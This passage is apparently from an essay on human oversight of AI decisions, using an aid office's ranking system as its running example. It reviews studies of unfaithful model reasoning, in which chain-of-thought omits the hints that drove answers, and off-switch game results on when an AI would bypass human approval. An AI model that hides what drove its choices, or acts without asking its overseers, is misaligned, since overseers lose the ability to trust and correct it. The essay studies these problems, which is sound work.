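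I think a good track record can give the caseworker a reason of her own to trust the system's predictions, but not its priorities. Patients take the dose that a pharmacist recommends without knowing the reasons for it, and we don't think of them as the pharmacist's instruments. But a track record requires a standard of success, and the caseworker's standard differs from the one built into the system's priorities. She could also have a good reason to follow the ranking if the council had examined and approved it. She would still need to know the reasons for individual refusals in order to notice when the ranking departed from what the council had approved.

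Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in a talk abstract, *The Reasons of AI Systems*, that it can be appropriate to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. They start from the premise that people use these systems because they work so well. It may sound odd to say that a sum of three numbers has reasons, but the caseworker does not need to settle this. She needs reasons that could justify refusing the couple, and it matters little to her whether those reasons are the system's, its designers' or the council's.

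### AllotNet, a design built to be questioned

*AllotNet* (Nowak, November 2026) describes a model that ranks households for humanitarian aid and is supposed to let aid workers question it. Its values are meant to come from Allot, an online study in six languages in which participants decide who should receive scarce aid in 27 dilemmas. The model uses such choices to estimate how much weight people give to seven ethical criteria. Because people differ, it keeps eight sets of weights and mixes them according to a participant's circumstances, such as language and country. The eight sets form a table of 120 numbers that a person can read.

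The software scores a household by converting an intake questionnaire into a value between 0 and 1 on each criterion, using a written formula. It then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, so an aid worker can see exactly how much each criterion contributed. A separate planner proposes packages of cash, vouchers or food and queues them for human review. People can veto its proposals and change the weights. Nowak's rule is that the system "may not reject anyone on its own".

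The readable weights only partly explain which households get a plan. The planner uses a neural network with 12,677 parameters to predict how much each package would help, and favours packages that close the most need per dollar. In a demonstration with 400,000 synthetic households and a budget of 12 million dollars, only 384 of the 1,000 households with the highest moral scores received a plan. The other 616 had nearly identical scores, but meeting their basic needs typically cost about 55 per cent more, because costs rise with household size. One household that lacked 97 per cent of the money for its basic needs got nothing, while another that lacked 6 per cent got a plan because about 40 dollars was enough to help it.

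An aid worker reading the weights would learn why the needier household scored highly but not why it was missing from the queue. The cause is a value choice in the planner's objective, which counts closing the same proportion of need equally for eight people and for two. Nowak discloses this and says reviewers need to know that the queue does not simply order households by need. The rule against rejecting anyone also protects people less than it seems to, because the budget reached 109,650 of the 272,508 households with a shortfall. If reviewers looked only at the queue, the rest would receive nothing even though nobody had refused them.

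Nowak validated AllotNet on 5.6 million simulated survey sessions, using imaginary participants whose values were fixed in advance, and has not trained it on real people's choices. The model recovered the participants' ranking of the seven criteria exactly. This is good evidence that the software can find preferences of the kind it assumes. But the simulation produced choices with the same sort of weighted sum that the model uses, so the test would not show whether real moral judgements work that way. Nowak also ran the scoring on four real household surveys, but none of them records who ought to have received aid. Nowak has left the screen where field workers would ask "why?" for future work, and is withholding the names of the seven criteria until August 2030 to avoid influencing participants, so outsiders can't yet challenge the weights.

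### Blame and the claimed trade-off

Lima and colleagues argue in a 2022 paper that explanations a system produces after its decision may also change whom people blame. A system that appears to give its reasons looks more like an agent, so people may blame it and overlook the company that built it. Explanations can also make the people who receive a decision appear to have more control than they do. If the aid office tells the mother that she would have qualified with a newer wage record, her neighbours may conclude that she should have updated it, although she didn't know the system relied on it. Lima and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this to escape responsibility.

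*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two surveys of 200 people each about bail decisions. Respondents blamed AI and human agents to a similar degree and expected both to justify their decisions. The surveys compared AI with humans, so they do not show that adding an explanation moves blame. It seems plausible to me that it does, and that some of the blame could move to the caseworker. On Schmidt's view, the explanation makes it fair to hold her accountable. It also lets the office say that she saw the reasons and signed anyway. That is unfair if she had two minutes per file or no power to change the result, so the office should record her working conditions as well as what appeared on her screen.

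Chiodo and colleagues go further and claim that the long exchanges between person and machine that they otherwise recommend involve an unavoidable trade-off between explainability and clear responsibility. They argue that the system's questions also change how the caseworker sees the case, so even a full log of the exchange may not show what led to a refusal.

"Explainability" here covers both the caseworker's understanding of the system while she works with it and an investigator's ability to trace a refusal to its cause afterwards. As the caseworker becomes more involved, her understanding should improve because she sees more of the intermediate steps, but tracing the refusal later becomes harder. Clear responsibility depends largely on tracing, so responsibility and traceability decline together rather than trading off against each other.

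I doubt that even this tension is unavoidable. Explaining what a computation did is different from predicting what it will do, though Chiodo and colleagues equate the two. Chess players can write down every move of a game that nobody could have predicted. Their formal model treats the machine as deterministic, so an investigator with a log could change the caseworker's third answer, run the system again and see exactly what it would have done next. Many language models choose words partly at random, so the log would also have to include their outputs. The investigator could not rerun the caseworker, who might have answered later questions differently, so tracing the person's part would be partly guesswork.

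Courts can sometimes assign responsibility without tracing a harm to one party. Chiodo and colleagues themselves describe British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a fatal disease, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could establish whose fibres had caused the illness, so the court made each employer liable in proportion to the worker's exposure there. A court could do something similar for a supplier, an aid office and a caseworker, but it would need some measure of how much each one contributed to the risk.

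### Whether the stated reasons drove the choice

If the aid office replaced its points system with a language model, the model could write a fluent explanation of every refusal, but that explanation would also be generated text and might not describe what produced the ranking. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what drove the choice. Brand and Nannini's argument depends on faithful explanations, since a caseworker cannot adopt or reject the system's reasons if the screen shows different ones.

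Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a caseworker should not assume that a detailed explanation is honest.

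In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin, Jett Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and checked whether the models systematically gave contradictory answers while justifying each one. They put the rate at 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

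The low figures offer limited reassurance, because this test only catches a model that contradicts itself. A model that always ranked pensioners low, and always gave some other reason, would pass. The hint experiment comes closer to testing for that problem, though a planted hint is an unusual influence. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in both studies, so an office would have to test the model it uses.

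Numerical explanations can also stop matching the model. Nowak cites 2026 work by Rabbi and colleagues, who found that storing a model's numbers at lower precision can change its explanations without changing its accuracy. AllotNet therefore keeps its table of 120 weights at full precision.

Unfaithful explanations can do harm even when the reasons they give are good ones. If an explanation cites a household's small arrears, and small arrears justify a refusal, the caseworker can defend refusing that household whatever the model was responding to. But across a thousand files, a factor missing from the explanations decides which households are refused for a plausible reason and which get the money. Caseworkers could approve every refusal of a pensioner on its stated merits and never discover that the model gives pensioners lower priority, which the council would have rejected.

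A caseworker can't tell from one explanation whether it leaves out something that affected the decision, but the office can test for this before relying on the system. It could submit the couple's file twice, the second time replacing the pension with a temporary wage of the same amount and changing nothing else. If the model refuses the pensioners, accepts the wage earners and cites rent arrears both times, the office knows that the model's explanations are leaving something out.

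## Models for choosing which cases a person should review

Comparing the mistakes a reviewer catches with the mistakes she adds shows whether she improves on the AI's decisions. To choose which cases she should review, an organization also needs to know how much harm each mistake does and how much of her attention each review takes.

### A rule for one file

Suppose the aid office's system has proposed a decision on one file. Let p be the chance that the proposal is wrong, and L the harm a wrong proposal does if nobody changes it. If the letter goes out unread, the expected harm is p × L. If a caseworker with a catch rate of k reads the file first, an expected harm of p × (1 − k) × L remains. Let f be the share of sound proposals that she wrongly overrides, and M the harm each wrongful override does. Her time costs c and the delay costs d. Review pays when

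p × L > p × (1 − k) × L + (1 − p) × f × M + c + d

Subtracting the harm she fails to prevent from both sides gives the rule:

p × k × L > c + d + (1 − p) × f × M

The left side is the harm she prevents, and the right side is what it costs to have her look.

The figures in this example are invented. L and M are both 100. They are equal because the budget covers a fixed number of grants, so a mistake by either the machine or the caseworker leaves a needier household without one. Time and delay together count as a loss of 0.5, and the caseworker overrides 2 per cent of sound proposals.

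| Chance the machine is wrong | Catch rate | Harm prevented | Cost of review | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.4 | Yes |
| 5% | 30% | 1.5 | 2.4 | No |
| 1% | 60% | 0.6 | 2.48 | No |
| 30% | 60% | 18 | 1.9 | Yes |

Wrongful overrides account for 1.9 of the 2.4 in the top row, so halving their rate would cut the total by 0.95, while halving the time and delay would cut it by only 0.25. Solving the rule for p shows that review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above about 4 per cent if the caseworker catches 60 per cent of mistakes, and above about 8 per cent if she catches 30 per cent. The margin in the top row is only 0.6, so review stops being worthwhile if waiting adds more than that, as it easily could for a family facing eviction on Friday. The values of k and f have to come from outside the formula, and researchers have measured them in experiments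 on whether people correct wrong machine choices.

### The reject option

The table is a reason to give the caseworker the files on which the machine is most likely to be wrong. C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, analysed this idea in papers of 1957 and 1970. In his method, the system estimates the probability of each possible answer and picks the most probable one, so its chance of error is one minus that probability. If this chance is higher than the cost of passing the case on divided by the cost of an error, the system declines to answer, which engineers call rejecting the case. If referring a file costs 4 and an error costs 100, the threshold is 4 per cent, so the system decides a file when it is 97 per cent sure and refers it when it is 90 per cent sure. Chow showed that no other rule based on the same probabilities makes fewer errors while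 rejecting the same share of cases.

Reviewing only selected files can reduce harm much more than reviewing all of them. Suppose the system makes a proposal for each of 1,000 files, gets 50 wrong, and flags 100 files that contain 30 of the mistakes. With the invented figures above and a catch rate of 60 per cent, reviewing all 1,000 files reduces total harm by 600, while reviewing only the flagged files reduces it by 1,610. The other 900 files contain so few mistakes that reviewing them increases total harm by 1,010.

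This depends on the system's probabilities being accurate. About one in ten of the files it gives a 10 per cent chance of error should turn out to be wrong. The mother who lost her job might go through without review, because her clear wage record from February would lead the system to estimate a low chance of error. The retired couple would almost certainly go through too, since their records are correct.

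Reviewing a random sample of unflagged files would help with both problems. In the invented example, reading 50 of them would cost about 56 more than it saved, but the office would learn how often the system is wrong when it is confident. Caseworkers would also see some pensioners' files, which they might never see if they read only flagged ones.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every case sent to a person. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed learning to defer, which trains a system to take account of what the person is good at. The office would train the system on past files that record the machine's inputs, the caseworker's decision and the correct answer. The system would learn to make predictions and, at the same time, to choose which files to pass on. Training penalises the system for its own errors when it decides a file itself.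 When it passes a file on, the penalty is for the caseworker's errors plus the use of her time. The system can therefore be poor at cases that the caseworker handles well, because it can pass them to her.

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, explains how deferral differs from oversight. An overseer sees the machine's prediction and accepts or rejects it. Under deferral, an additional rule assigns each case to either the machine or the person to decide alone. The caseworker's catch rate then no longer matters. If h is how often she gets this kind of case wrong when she decides it herself, the office should defer to her when p × L exceeds h × L + c + d.

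Suppose a wrong decision counts as 100 units of loss and a caseworker's time on a file counts as 0.5. The system has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about a household whose wage record is out of date, while a caseworker who phones the household is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The expected loss is 30 if the system decides and 5.5 if it defers to the caseworker, so it should defer. The system may be just as unsure about an application with an illegible rent statement, but if a caseworker would misread the statement 35 per cent of the time, the expected loss from deferring is 35.5 and the system should decide. Chow's rule would treat the two files alike because the system is equally unsure about both.

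The number of errors is hard to minimise directly because it changes in whole steps, while the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020) dealt with this by adding "defer" to the list of possible answers, so that the aid system would choose among paying, refusing and deferring. If q(answer) is the probability the system assigns to an answer, their basic penalty for each past case is −log q(correct answer), plus −log q(defer) if the person decided that case correctly. The second term raises the probability of deferring on the kinds of file that people get right. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this penalty leads to the best rule, which is to defer when the person is more likely to be right than the machine's best answer.

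Madras and colleagues reported that deferral improved accuracy, fairness or both, even with simulated decision-makers who were inconsistent or biased. But the method needs a correct answer for every past case. If the office takes those answers from the old ranking, refusing the retired couple counts as correct, so a caseworker who wanted to pay them is marked as mistaken, and the system would learn to keep pensioners' files away from her. Correct answers can also go out of date. Punzi and colleagues' main example is an online forum whose moderation guidelines change often and leave room for interpretation. A rule trained on last year's decisions might be wrong about which messages now need a moderator.

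### Too few reviewers

These rules consider one case at a time, so a system following them could refer 400 files on a day when the office can read only 60. The office should instead rank files by the gain from review (the harm prevented minus the costs) and work down the list until time runs out. If some files take longer, it should rank them by gain per minute. A file that gains 20 in forty minutes should come after two files that each gain 12 in twenty minutes.

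In busy months, a file therefore needs a higher chance of error to get a reviewer. A caseworker might review a household with a 10 per cent chance of wrongful refusal in June but not in December, although nothing about the household has changed. A council that objects to this could guarantee review for some groups, such as families with infants, and accept a smaller total gain from review.

The number of files a person reads also affects the catch rate. Suppose a caseworker catches 60 per cent of mistakes when she reads 100 files and 30 per cent when she reads a thousand. With the invented figures, reading the 100 flagged files still reduces harm by 1,610 compared with no review, but reading all thousand now increases it by 900.

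### The off-switch game

In deferral, the office's designers choose when the machine hands over a case. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a machine that chooses its own actions would have any reason to let a person overrule it. The paper models this as a game between a person and a robot. The robot is built to do what is best for the person, but has only an uncertain estimate of what that is. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the plan or switch the robot off.

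Suppose the aid system could start paying grants directly to landlords. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the council would welcome this, which would be worth 10, and a 30 per cent chance that the council would oppose it, which would be worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the system asks first, and the council reliably allows what it wants and stops what it doesn't, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Asking is therefore worth 6 more than acting at once, because the council's answer tells the system what the council wants. A random power cut could also stop the plan, but the system would gain nothing by risking one, because power cuts don't depend on what the council wants.

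Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by asking a perfectly rational person before it acts, and that it gains by asking if it thinks the outcome could be good or bad. The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it puts the chance of approval at 99 per cent, acting is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9.

The result can fail when the person makes mistakes. Suppose the council misjudges the plan one time in ten, whichever way it should have decided. At 70 per cent confidence, asking is still much better, at 5.7 against 1. At 99 per cent it is worse, at 8.89 against 9.7, so the system should act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. For beliefs that follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the gain from waiting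 is

σ² × R − |μ| × C

R measures how strongly the person's choice responds to what is at stake, and C is the chance that the person overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. Waiting for the person is worth more when the robot is unsure and the person's answers reflect real value. It is worth less when the robot expects a large benefit or harm and the person is likely to overrule it.

This is the review rule with c and d set to zero. At 99 per cent confidence, p is 0.01, k is 0.9, L is 20, f is 0.1 and M is 10, so review would prevent 0.18 of harm and cause 0.99. In the aid office, managers can estimate p from past errors, but in the game the robot relies on its own estimate, so an overconfident robot would bypass people in cases where it should have asked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that overconfident systems will be hard to correct and underconfident ones will be of little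 use. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. An office that cannot check how well a system judges its own uncertainty has good reason to make approval compulsory for serious decisions, whatever the system's incentives.

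Even a perfectly rational person may not be worth asking if the machine has information that she lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant must decide whether to run code that deletes files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but only the assistant can tell which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Running old code on the new version has a payoff of −1 because it fails harmlessly, and running new code on the old version has a payoff of −5 because it crashes the machine.

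If the assistant always asks, the user should allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks about new code. So the best joint plan sometimes bypasses a user who makes no errors of reasoning. But if the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could choose correctly every time, for an average of 2. It is therefore worth asking reviewers more often when they are told what the machine has found, which is another reason to show caseworkers dated facts and priorities. Partial disclosure is less reliable. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the machine defer less in the best joint plan.

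Garber and colleagues, like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, assume that asking the person carries no penalty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a penalty for asking and has the machine learn the person's preferences from her past choices. In a thousand simulations, each with 30 noisy choices to learn from, a machine that kept only a single best estimate of the preferences never deferred to her, while machines that also tracked the uncertainty of the estimate often did. With a penalty for asking, a machine that is certain of the preferences never defers, even to a perfectly rational person, and an uncertain one defers only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty.

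Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise the machine for sending messages. That makes sense for a user whose assistant interrupts her a few times a day. In the aid office, though, caseworkers have limited time, and referrals take it up whether or not the system is penalised for them. The office could instead set a fixed number of referrals per day, so that the system is not rewarded for saving caseworkers' time by deciding difficult files itself.

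### Harms that people dispute

Someone has to choose values for the two harms, L and M. With p at 5 per cent, k at 60 per cent and the other figures unchanged, review is worthwhile if both harms are set at 100. A councillor might set both at 40, because a refused household can apply again next month. Review would then prevent 1.2 of harm and cost 1.26, so it would not be worthwhile. The break-even point is about 45, so review is worthwhile only if a missed grant matters at least 90 times or so as much as the cost of having someone read a file. Better data on wages or rent would not settle whether it matters that much.

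Another councillor might hold that a missed grant does twice as much harm to a family with an infant. Doubling L for those families alone lowers the error chance at which review is worthwhile from about 4 per cent to about 2 per cent, so more of their files go to caseworkers. Choosing a software package's default settings can settle such questions without debate. The basic version of learning to defer counts every wrong answer as one error, so it treats all wrong refusals as equally harmful. The council, or someone it has authorised, should set these harm weights and publish them.

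People can also disagree about how likely the machine is to be wrong. Refusing the retired couple is almost certainly correct by the ranking's own standard but almost certainly wrong by the council's aims. If the council's aims are the test, the ranking itself needs correcting, because reviewing individual cases will not catch every mistake. If the ranking wrongly refuses 40 pensioner households a month and caseworkers catch 60 per cent of those mistakes, 16 households are still wrongly refused.

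### When people cannot decide

The models also assume that a person who considers a case will reach a view. Research on kidney allocation suggests that people often don't, or that they change their view while thinking about it. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. They also studied indecision, whereas earlier research had mostly studied strict preferences, in which people have to pick a patient.

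For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about similar choices. On the two comparisons that everyone saw, the participants split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8. Four changed their minds during the interview about which facts mattered. One had said that a patient's expected working hours were irrelevant, then used them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six lacked confidence in their judgements, and some said that more information might change their answer. One participant chose a patient with a dependent and added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Seventeen of the 20 wanted AI used cautiously, with significant human oversight. The sample is small and the patients were imaginary, but the interviews show that people can give inconsistent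 answers because they have thought harder. A model trained only on final choices would treat that inconsistency as noise.

Language models hesitate much less than people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same dilemmas that people had answered. People chose the less popular patient in 17 per cent of responses, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent for the models. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when given that option. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed little, although some models responded to the wording. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku hesitated most, but still much less than people.

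Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions from 132 people. Training made the models better at predicting people's choices, and one model's accuracy rose from 45 to 66 per cent when coin flips were among the possible answers. But the trained models missed more than 75 per cent of the cases in which people were undecided, and more than 60 per cent of the cases they labelled undecided were ones in which people had made a choice. Newer models may do better, but an office should test them before using their undecided answers to select cases for people to review.

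The way researchers collect people's choices can make the problem worse. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, considers people who have to choose between options they cannot rank. They may pick at random, and so pick differently next time. A machine that learns from these choices will treat them as unreliable, and in the off-switch game it has less reason to consult an unreliable person. Forcing caseworkers to choose while the system learns could therefore teach it to stop consulting them about the hardest moral cases. Benavoli and colleagues argue that people should be able to say that they cannot rank two options. In the aid office, a "cannot decide" button would be a simple way to allow this.

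Dickerson and colleagues suggest that indecision can signal a need for further deliberation and scrutiny. It is a reason to involve people, but passing the case to a single caseworker is often the wrong response, because she may be just as undecided. If two households have equally strong claims, choosing either one does no harm that a reviewer could prevent, so L in the review rule is zero and reviewing the case wastes her time. A lottery would be cheaper and arguably fairer, if the council had approved it.

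The right response depends on why people hesitate over a case. If caseworkers are unsure whether an eviction notice is real, someone should phone the landlord, and deferring the case to a person is worth the effort. If they cannot say whether lasting hardship should count for more than the chance of recovery, the council should settle the question once, for all the households affected. If a caseworker's view changes while she discusses a case, she probably needs a colleague and more time, which she won't have if the office sends her every close case that month.

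If caseworkers already decide some files without seeing the ranking, to keep in practice, the office could give each of those files to two caseworkers and ask them to write down why whenever they hesitate. Their reasons would show which of these problems is most common, and their disagreements would show where the system's confidence is misplaced. For example, if both hesitate over a pensioner couple that the system refuses with 99 per cent certainty, the office could take the question to the council, even though Chow's rule would never have flagged the case.

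## Experiments on whether people correct wrong machine choices

Researchers estimate how often people catch an adviser's mistakes, and how often they wrongly override it, by controlling when the adviser is wrong and counting how often people follow its advice. This is simple when the question has a settled answer, such as whether a heartbeat is abnormal. Moral questions usually have no agreed answer, so most experiments on moral advice measure how much the advice changes people's judgments.

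### Advice on moral choices

*Zombies in the Loop* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2021) reports three online experiments with 1,593 US residents. In the first, each participant imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger. Some played a recruiter with one vacancy, some a prosecutor deciding which of two suspicious firms to raid, and some an official with one free place on a kidney list. The recruiter thought the stranger was better qualified but felt an obligation to the friend. Each participant then received advice, assigned at random, that favouring the friend was either acceptable or unacceptable. About half believed the advice came from an impartial person, and the others believed it came from an algorithm modelled on impartial people's judgements.

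Twenty per cent of participants favoured the friend when the algorithm's advice was that doing so was unacceptable, and 34 per cent did when its advice was that it was acceptable. With a human adviser, the figures were 23 and 43 per cent, but the difference between the two advisers' effects could be due to chance. In the second experiment, participants followed the algorithm's advice even though they had learned that nobody knew what it was based on. In the third, the adviser was either a convicted criminal or an algorithm imitating convicted criminals. Participants ignored the criminal, but the algorithm still influenced them.

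The third result is the most worrying for human oversight, because participants did not act on a plain warning about the algorithm. But they received $1.25 whatever they chose, and in the story nobody would ever learn whether they had followed the advice. A caseworker whose files may be audited has more reason to be careful.

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), the same team asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after its release, and its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. They then showed one of these answers to people facing a dilemma in which pushing a stranger off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Most people ordinarily reject the push. Among participants who read an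 answer supporting the sacrifice, 63 per cent approved of sacrificing the stranger, compared with 25 per cent of those who read an answer opposing it.

Afterwards, 80 per cent said they would have judged the same way without advice, while only 67 per cent said the same of the other participants. But the judgements they said they would have made on their own also differed according to the advice they had read. An aid office therefore can't find out how much the ranking influences its caseworkers by asking them.

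The percentages from Krügel and colleagues cover only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. The study had no comparison group without advice, so the 38-point gap is the difference between people given opposite answers, not the amount either answer changed people's judgments.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether people follow a chatbot's advice because of its arguments. They repeated the bridge experiment with 1,269 people and deleted the reasons from half of the answers. With reasons, the earlier result held up, and 70 per cent approved of the push after advice in favour and 27 per cent after advice against. Without reasons, the figures were 77 and 23 per cent, and the difference from the answers with reasons was not statistically significant.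 Advice from an unnamed "moral advisor" produced the same pattern. The team concluded that people welcome any advice that relieves them of a painful choice. Participants who followed the advice found it more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT, although the wording was identical and they considered ChatGPT less of a moral authority.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) extended the work in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice influenced their decisions about as much as an expert's did. It had little effect on judgements based on negative emotions, and none when it recommended taking a small reward immediately. People who were more afraid of making a wrong decision followed both kinds of adviser more, whether or not they trusted AI, which fits the idea that advice offers relief from a hard choice.

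People often say they would not take moral advice from a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Participants who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die, and none described following it blindly. These statements are weak evidence that people decide independently, because the trolley participants were poor judges of how much they had been influenced.

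The reluctance also shrinks once people see the AI's advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used readers' dilemmas from the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. Before seeing any advice, people preferred a human expert to an AI in 72.6 per cent of choices. When other people read the columnist's answer beside GPT-4's, 53.2 per cent favoured the columnist's if the answers were labelled, and 46.3 per cent if they were not. Part of the drop from 72.6 to 53.2 per cent may come from the wording of the question, because the first group said whose advice they would prefer to receive and the others said which answer was more useful. None of the advice was deliberately bad, so the study measures people's willingness to listen to an AI but not whether they would notice a poor answer.

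People do react when they see a machine behave badly. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI, describes a drone-training scenario in which participants accepted advice more readily from an AI that followed ethical principles than from one that disregarded them. In *Zombies in the Loop*, by contrast, each piece of advice looked reasonable by itself, and the warnings concerned where it came from. The ranking that disfavours pensioners also looks reasonable when each file is reviewed separately.

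These experiments used old chatbot answers. By the time of the follow-up, ChatGPT recognised the trolley dilemma and declined to take sides. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas shifted between versions towards saving the greater number. More consistent advice would remove the contradictions that Krügel and colleagues exploited, but it could make the chatbot's influence harder to notice. If a system leans the same way for everyone, coworkers may agree and take their agreement as a sign that they are right, whereas contradictory advice would leave them disagreeing, which may prompt them to ask why.

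### A simulated decision to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people a task with a right answer, in which a mistake could mean killing imagined civilians. Participants saw eight aerial photographs in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, but participants did not know its opinions were random. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

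The first experiment had 135 participants, mostly students, and the second had 423 people online. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their first answers had been right 72 and 65 per cent of the time, but in the rounds where the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 54 and 41 per cent of the time. The robot's appearance mattered little. Participants deferred about equally to a life-sized humanoid and to a projection of it, and they changed their answers in 65 per cent of cases when a machine showed its verdict in a text box, compared with 68 per cent for an animated humanoid.

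Participants had some reason to change their answers. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9, and anyone who disagrees with a more accurate partner and has no other information should usually give way. Their mistake was believing that the robot was good at the task, even though it had told them it could be wrong and they never learned which answers were right. The robot's randomness was also hard to spot. A robot that was right nine times in ten would have disagreed with a typical participant in the first experiment about four times in 12 rounds, and this one disagreed six times.

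Caseworkers who never learn what happened to the households they refused also get no feedback. The experiment suggests that without feedback, people can rely on a machine's reputation instead of evidence about its accuracy. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident at the start, averaging 66 out of 100, than those who changed it, who averaged 49. Participants were also more reluctant to give up a judgement that a site held civilians than one that it held enemies.

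Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures and that their participants had no relevant expertise. The participants' mistakes were also factual, about which symbol they had seen. They did not have to decide how many civilian deaths a strike could justify, so the experiment shows people deferring to the machine about what they saw, in a setting where that determines who dies.

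### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers reduce discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back. These people became the "applicants" for jobs and loans. The researchers then trained models to predict how well applicants had done from their characteristics. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones left them out.

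In a 2023 experiment, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, some with a fair model and some with a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed how each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade.

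Professionals followed the two kinds of model equally often, so the warning made no measurable difference. Without a model, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the advantage for women disappeared but the one for Germans remained. With the generic model, which favoured men and Germans, they discriminated against women and Italians. They did not filter out the machine's bias, and their own preferences influenced their choices as much with a model as without one.

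However, participants often did not follow the model. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model. People who design review processes therefore have to expect reviewers to wrongly override the model as well as miss its errors, and sometimes the same people will do both.

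This experiment comes closer than the others to a disagreement about values. In the researchers' tests, the generic hiring model was right about 91 per cent of applicants and the fair one about 85 per cent, although they did not check either on a separate set of people. A recruiter who followed the generic model could therefore make better predictions and earn more while treating women worse. Objecting on principle meant giving up some expected pay. In *Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023), the three researchers who ran the ChatGPT studies found a similar weakness, with people taking advantage of a machine's bad decisions instead of correcting them. They suggested reversing the roles, so that the person decides and the machine corrects.

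In interviews, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer. They did not want to challenge its guidelines and asked for clearer instructions on when to override a recommendation. They also believed their strength was judging an applicant's particular circumstances, but the experiment gave them little chance to do this because they saw only six characteristics and could not speak to anyone. Using working professionals is an advantage over the trolley studies, but the participants were choosing people to add up numbers and earned about six euros or less from the choice.

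### Diagnosis with a failing AI

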